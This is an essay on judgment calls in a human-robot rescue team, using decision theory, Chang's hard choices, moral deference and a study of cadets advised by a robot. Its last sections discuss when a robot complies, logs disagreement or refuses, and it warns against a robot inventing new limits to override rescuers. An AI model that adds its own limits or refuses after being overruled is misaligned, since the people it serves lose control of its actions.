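A commander who can overrule everyone on the team can also end the discussion, and with casualties waiting she will have to at some point. If the reasons given by then have not settled the matter, she has to make a judgment call.

In a judgment call, the available reasons do not settle the matter in time, so someone has to decide and answer for the result. Those reasons include everything the team could learn before the deadline, such as facts the robot has not yet reported. The choice of corridor isn't a judgment call yet if nobody has asked the robot about the strain and its answer would settle the matter.

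Unlike a guess, a judgment call rests on reasons. If two corridors look identical from the entrance and the commander picks the left one, she is guessing. If dust may have fouled the sensor and she chooses B because a needless detour would mean one fewer rescue while a collapse would prevent them all, she has reasons she can defend, although they do not prove her right.

Nobody has to defend a preference, such as liking lemon sorbet better than apple pie, but a commander has to defend a decision to send people under a ceiling that could collapse.

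An unexplained order also differs from a judgment call. An order is unexplained when the commander doesn't give her reasons, however strong they are. She may say "Take A" because of conclusive news that she has no time to pass on. When she makes a judgment call, she can still explain fully what is in doubt.

### Four sources, and the idea of a demonstrable answer

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, from judgmental tasks, such as jury verdicts. An intellective task has an answer that one member can show the others to be correct. In a judgmental task, the group succeeds simply by reaching agreement. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, list the conditions that Laughlin and his colleague Ellis set for a demonstrable answer:

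1. The group agrees on a system, such as arithmetic, for reaching the answer.
2. It has enough information to work the answer out.
3. At least one member knows the answer and is willing and able to demonstrate it.
4. The others can recognise a correct answer when they see one.

Few tasks meet all of these conditions, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a matter of degree. Demonstrability also depends on who is in the group, because a proof does not help people who cannot follow it.

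The conditions help to separate four sources of judgment calls:

| Source | Example in the corridor | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The robot's data would convince the commander in an hour, but she has three minutes | Time to demonstrate the answer |
| Evidence that stays ambiguous | Dust may have fouled the sensor, and nobody can say how badly | Enough information |
| Values without an agreed ranking | The safety of two rescuers counts against the lives of three strangers | An agreed system for reaching the answer |
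| Expertise that the expert cannot put into words | A veteran rescuer dislikes the sound of the floor | The ability to demonstrate the answer |

When evidence is ambiguous, the team's facts still support both options after everyone has shared them, unlike in a hidden profile, where pooling the facts reveals the best option. More discussion then helps only if it leads to a new observation, such as a second sensor's reading.

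The veteran's unease is like the output of a classifier that cannot explain itself, and the commander can likewise ask how often it has been right. If the veteran has often stopped a team and most of those floors later gave way, her unease is good evidence and may even be enough to decide the question. But few veterans have such a record, because a team that turns back seldom learns whether the floor would have held.

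A single decision can include some parts with demonstrably correct answers and others that require judgment. In one of Laughlin's experiments, which Levine and Smith describe, groups tried to discover a rule, such as "diamonds", that governed a sequence of playing cards. Anyone could check whether a proposed rule fitted the cards so far. When several rules fitted, no one could show which to test next, and groups often chose by how many members supported each. In the corridor, estimating how far dust has changed the sensor's error rates requires judgment, but the arithmetic that follows can be checked.

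### When the reasons run out

A choice can stay open even when everyone knows all the facts. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) describes choices in which each option is better in some respects, but neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Before the sensor gives any reading, corridor A offers three rescues with a 20% chance that the ceiling falls on two rescuers, while corridor B offers two safe rescues. A commander who cares about both the casualties and her own people might find neither option better.

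Does that make them equally good? Chang uses what she calls the small improvement argument to show that it need not. Here is the argument applied to the corridors:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A prop that raises A's chance of holding from 80% to 82% makes A better than it was.
3. The improved A is still not better than B.
4. If A and B had been equally good, any improvement to A would have made it better than B. So they were not equally good.

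On Chang's account, choosing between rescuers' safety and strangers' lives is hard because the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par can be compared and are close in overall value, but they differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang doesn't think the lack of a common scale explains the difficulty. No unit measures a slice of apple pie against a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly contributes more to a life.

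When neither corridor seems better to the commander, one may still be better without her knowing it. Chang describes a case in which ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Someone tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to her now. She may find that neither does, and that adding cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it better than the sorbet. The commander doesn't have that authority over how to weigh other people's lives, and Chang accepts that practical certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake. So the commander will seldom know whether the corridors are on a par or she has overlooked something. She can still ask whether any fact she could get in time would change her mind. If none would, she should stop discussing the ceiling, whichever explanation is correct.

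Chang thinks that a person in a hard choice can either drift into one option or commit to it. Committing means putting oneself behind some feature of an option, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy, and this creates a new reason to choose it. The idea suits careers better than rescues, because two reasonable commanders could commit in opposite ways, and whether the people in A got help would then depend on who was on duty. A rescue service can reduce this luck by deciding in advance, with its rescuers, how much danger it will accept. That may also be a hard choice, but the service can make it without time pressure.

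In the later essay *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that it is never intrinsically permissible to settle a hard choice by flipping a coin. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities draws a similar lesson for medical decisions, where it still makes sense to deliberate hard and choose actively. "Intrinsically" refers only to how the options compare, and Chang counts saving time as an extrinsic consideration. The argument therefore does not forbid a commander to save time by picking quickly when people are dying.

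Chang also wants decision-making machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a human when they face one. She told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that current AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and force a solution when none of these is true. The corridor robot does this if it ranks the corridors by expected rescues alone, because one number will always be higher unless they tie.

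### Solving a problem or making a judgment

A group's beliefs about its task can affect how it uses its information. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) had university students read a murder mystery and then meet to identify the culprit. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case. Others believed the evidence was insufficient and they would have to judge who was most likely guilty. When the critical clues were unshared before the discussion, 67% of the groups that believed they could solve the case found the culprit, compared with 35% of those that believed they had to make a judgment. The groups that believed they could solve the case also focused more on the critical clues.

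So a commander who announces "this one's a judgment call" before the robot has reported may make the team less likely to find the fact that would settle it. She would do better to begin by asking what would show that A is safe or unsafe. The experiment does not show that she should keep asking indefinitely, because every group had a solvable case and none was losing lives while it talked. If the evidence is ambiguous, a team that believes it can find the answer may keep looking for too long.

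According to Levine and Smith, a group needs only one member to propose the right answer when its correctness is obvious once stated, as in an algebra problem. When it is less obvious, as with vocabulary or general knowledge, the group tends to adopt the answer only if two members propose it. On questions of judgment, the larger faction usually wins. The robot starts as a minority of one with a reading that nobody else can confirm, so it is at a particular disadvantage if the team treats the choice as a matter of opinion. If the commander asks for the reading and works through the error rates aloud, the rescuers can at least check the reasoning.

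### How long talk is worth its cost

Suppose that each minute of delay reduces expected rescues by 0.1, whichever corridor the team takes. After a warning, switching from A to B gains 1.08. If talking for *t* minutes has a probability *p* of bringing about the switch, it is worthwhile as long as

1.08*p* > 0.1*t*.

Talk that is sure to change the decision is therefore worth up to about 11 minutes. If it has a one in two chance of changing the decision, the limit is about 5.4 minutes. If there is a one in four chance that the commander knows of a second crew heading for B, she should switch in only three cases out of four, and the limit is about eight minutes.

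By comparison, a one-sentence warning that takes five seconds reduces expected rescues by only about 0.008, so the robot should give it even if it has only a one in a hundred chance of changing the decision.

The limits show when talk has used up everything it could gain, which is much later than the best time to stop. Another minute is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a switch by more than 0.1 / 1.08, or about nine percentage points. With some invented chances, an exchange might go like this:

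| Length of the exchange | Chance that the commander switches | Expected gain after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60% | 0.64 |
| One sentence and one minute | 75% | 0.70 |
| One sentence and two minutes | 80% | 0.66 |
| One sentence and five minutes | 82% | 0.38 |

The team should stop after the first minute, although the exchange would still beat silence after five.

The harm done by a minute's delay will seldom be constant. If the team has to walk to the point where the corridors divide anyway, the commander and the robot can talk on the way with almost no delay. If a casualty has air for another ten minutes, losing the eleventh minute does far more harm than losing the first. The formula also assumes that switching is right. If the commander knows of a second crew, moving to B would lose 0.92 expected rescues, so the robot should use its second sentence to ask about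 B instead of repeating the warning.

A group may find it hard to stop discussing a problem by itself when no answer is obviously correct. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of people who imagine they are stranded astronauts choosing which equipment to carry back to base. Even after finding a good answer, such a group may keep talking to convince itself that there is no better one. If the commander says at the start "we decide at the junction", the group can stop there without having to convince itself first.

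### Facts from the robot, values from people

The calculations so far have counted casualties reached and ignored the danger to the rescuers. Now assume that a collapse would kill both of them, and let *w* be the number of extra rescues that would justify one expected death among the rescuers. The answer to whether the team should enter A then depends on *w*:

| Situation | Extra rescues from choosing A | Expected rescuer deaths in A | A is better if *w* is below |
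|---|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| No warning | 0.92 | 0.05 | 17 |
| Warning | −1.08 | 1.38 | A is never better |
| Warning, and a second crew is on its way to B | 0.92 | 1.38 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the second crew will reach the people in B, so the alternative to entering A is to stay outside. An order to enter A looked right when only casualties counted, but if the commander gives a rescuer's life the same weight as a casualty's, she should keep the team out.

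The robot can produce this table without assuming a value for *w*. Chang would doubt that a precise exchange rate exists, but a range is enough to determine when the robot should hand the question over. If the service accepts any value from 0.5 to 5, A is better when the sensor is quiet, and B is better after a warning with no second crew. In the other two situations, the better choice depends on where *w* falls in that range, so a person has to decide.

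If the commander took the robot's word for *w*, as she does for the strain, she would be practising moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because someone else makes it. Many philosophers are uneasy about this. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so seems not to have done everything a moral agent should. The philosopher Alison Hills accepts that people can learn moral reasons this way. But she thinks that testimony cannot pass on understanding, and that without understanding a person cannot really act for those reasons.

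Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, defend a limited form of deference. Someone may know that solidarity with fellow union members supports going on strike without fully understanding why it outweighs the other considerations. In their view, she can still strike for that reason while relying on a colleague's judgment. They argue that joint decisions often need this kind of deference, because moral competence is uneven and people who are good at one kind of moral question tend to assume they are good at all of them.

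In Jones and Schroeter's main example, a university committee is appointing a philosopher and has agreed to look for philosophical excellence. The philosophers on the committee cannot make the Dean see that their candidate is the best. He measures excellence as people do in his own field, and threatens to block the appointment because he cannot in good conscience endorse a judgment he doesn't share. Jones and Schroeter call this attitude "convince me, or you must be wrong". They think he should have trusted the philosophers and endorsed the appointment for their reasons.

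A commander who rejected every warning she could not follow, including the veteran's unease about the floor or the output of a classifier with a good record, would make the Dean's mistake. But it doesn't follow that she should take *w* from the robot. The philosophers deserve trust because they have experience of judging philosophy. The robot has a record with ceilings but none with weighing lives, and it could not easily acquire one, because no later event can show that *w* should have been 2 in the way that a collapse can show that a warning was right. The robot's value for *w* comes from the people who built or trained it, and the commander may not know who they were or what they had in mind.

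The commander can therefore sometimes reasonably defer on values, either to a paramedic with long experience of deciding whom to treat first or to a rule the service has adopted about acceptable risk. The robot can remind her of the rule, but she has no basis for treating the robot itself as an expert on values. Raz's idea of piecemeal authority leads to the same conclusion, since expertise about a ceiling doesn't give anyone authority over how to weigh lives.

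The rescuers have a stronger claim to be heard. Jones and Schroeter note that a moral community has reason to include people in a decision even where they lack expertise, because those it excludes may be unable to support the result. The rescuers also know how much danger they are willing to face. But they should not decide by a vote, because the casualties, who stand to lose most, could not take part. The commander should decide, since she answers for the decision and has the widest view of the operation, but she should keep to risks that the rescuers have knowingly accepted.

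### Cadets advised by a robot

A robot can still influence decisions about values when those decisions are left to people. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a study of 62 American military cadets who spent three months working with an assistant on command-and-control exercises. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, each cadet faced an imaginary wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, with three compromises in between.

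The cadets first chose without advice. They then read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing civilians, and chose again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

| | Robot assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first recommendation | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
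| Of those, changed again after the second | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first recommendation, 16 eventually returned to their original one. Across the whole group, about a third protected civilians more in their final choice than in their first, and only one protected them less.

Few cadets said they were simply obeying, never more than 8% of the answers. Most gave their own reasons, and these changed with the advice. After the first recommendation, 49% mentioned reducing total deaths, compared with 22% after the second. Some said outright that they did not trust a computer's morals.

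The recommendations contained no new facts and only stressed one consideration over another, yet nearly half the cadets changed their minds. Some of this may have been good reasoning, since advice can draw attention to something a person has neglected. But nearly all of those cadets changed their minds again when the same assistant reversed its recommendation, and it is hard to see that reversal as evidence about which policy was right.

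The study has important limits. Every cadet received the recommendations in the same order, and no group chose three times without advice, so being asked again may explain some of the changes. The human group had only 21 cadets, so the similar percentages do not establish that robots and people are equally influential. The advice was written text, and the cadets had no real soldiers or civilians to answer to.

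A corridor robot that says only "take B" may shift the commander's view of how much danger is acceptable without either of them mentioning it. *Robots in the moral loop* recommends that advisers present competing values together. The robot could say, "A has a 31% chance of holding, with three casualties beyond it and two rescuers at risk. B is safe, with two casualties beyond it." If the commander then asks for a recommendation, the robot should also state the assumption behind it, for example that it has given a rescuer's life and a casualty's the same weight.

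### "Judgment call" as an excuse

A commander who wants to take A could use the term "judgment call" to avoid listening. She hears that there is a warning and replies that the decision is hers. Nobody can prove her wrong, because a judgment call by definition has no proof. The objection is that the term protects her more than it helps the casualties.

One reply is that she may make a judgment call only after the robot has told the team what it knows, and that she should pass on what she knows too if there is time. The definition supports this, since a choice that the robot's reading would settle isn't a judgment call. If everyone accepts the error rates and no second crew is coming, B is better after a warning at any value of *w*. Choosing A would then be a mistake, even if she called it a judgment call.

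The reply deals with a commander who refuses to hear the warning, but not with one who hears it and ignores it. It helps to also require her to say briefly what is still open, such as "the sensor may be fouled" or "I have to weigh the rescuers' safety". Other people can often check such a statement afterwards. If she blamed dust for all five warnings she received over 20 operations, and the logs show that the air was clean on four of those occasions, the dust was an excuse. A commander who acts on experience she cannot put into words can say only that, and a reviewer would have to judge her by her results over many operations.

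She could also cause the shortage of time herself by waiting until the last minute to ask the robot anything. A reviewer should therefore consider what the team could have learned if she had asked as soon as she reasonably could. But in a real emergency, such as when the ceiling starts to move, the robot should shout or halt at once and can explain afterwards.

### After the decision

Once the commander has heard the warning and decided, the robot should normally comply. If Miller is right that robots cannot have duties, this is a requirement on the people who design it. Part of the case for complying comes from what her decision tells the robot. Suppose there was a one in four chance that she knew of a second crew heading for B, and that without such news she would wrongly dismiss a warning one time in ten. If she now repeats the order to enter A without giving a reason, the probability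 that she knows of a second crew rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.77.

Counting only casualties, A then has 0.92 expected rescues and B has 0.46, so the robot should expect A to be better even though nobody has told it why. This holds as long as she wrongly dismisses fewer than about 29% of warnings. It also requires that she heard the warning, because an order she gave without knowing about it would not support the inference.

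Complying includes doing the job well. The robot should keep watching the beams and guide the rescuers away from the weakest one. If it moved slowly to show its disagreement, it would delay help for the casualties and leave the rescuers wondering whether it had found something new.

When the robot disagrees with the commander, it should also record what it measured, what it reported and when, what it recommended, and what the commander replied. These entries are especially useful for checking the sensor, because a team that enters A despite a warning finds out whether the ceiling holds. A single case proves little, because A holds after 31% of warnings even if the sensor works perfectly. Records from many operations would show how good the warnings and overrides have been.

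Such a record could make a commander too cautious. If she expects an inquiry to quote the robot against her, she may defer to it even when she has good grounds to overrule it. The service can reduce this pressure by recording her reasons beside the robot's and by reviewing the warnings she followed as well as those she rejected.

After that, the robot should raise the matter again only if the facts change in a way that could affect the decision. A repeated warning from the same sensor may add nothing, but the robot should immediately report a warning from a second, independent one. It should also speak up if it hears that the second crew has turned back, or if its objection no longer applies because a new prop has relieved the beam.

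Finally, the robot should refuse an instruction only if following it would break a limit that the service has stated in advance. If the robot could invent new limits during the operation, it could overrule the rescuers whenever they rejected its advice. One sensible limit would be never to lead people under a ceiling that will probably fail unless they have heard the warning and agreed to go. This limit would apply in corridor A, where the chance of failure after a single warning is 69%. It would not give the robot a veto, because the rescuers could still choose to go.

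Limits set in advance will not cover everything, so the service also needs a broader limit against obvious and serious harm to people who have not accepted the risk. Broader wording will require the robot to interpret it more often, so more of its refusals will depend on its own judgment. Refusing only part of an order can reduce the harm from a mistake. If the rescuers have not agreed to enter A, the robot can decline to lead them and offer to go in alone, which would put only a machine at risk and might give the commander a better view of the ceiling.
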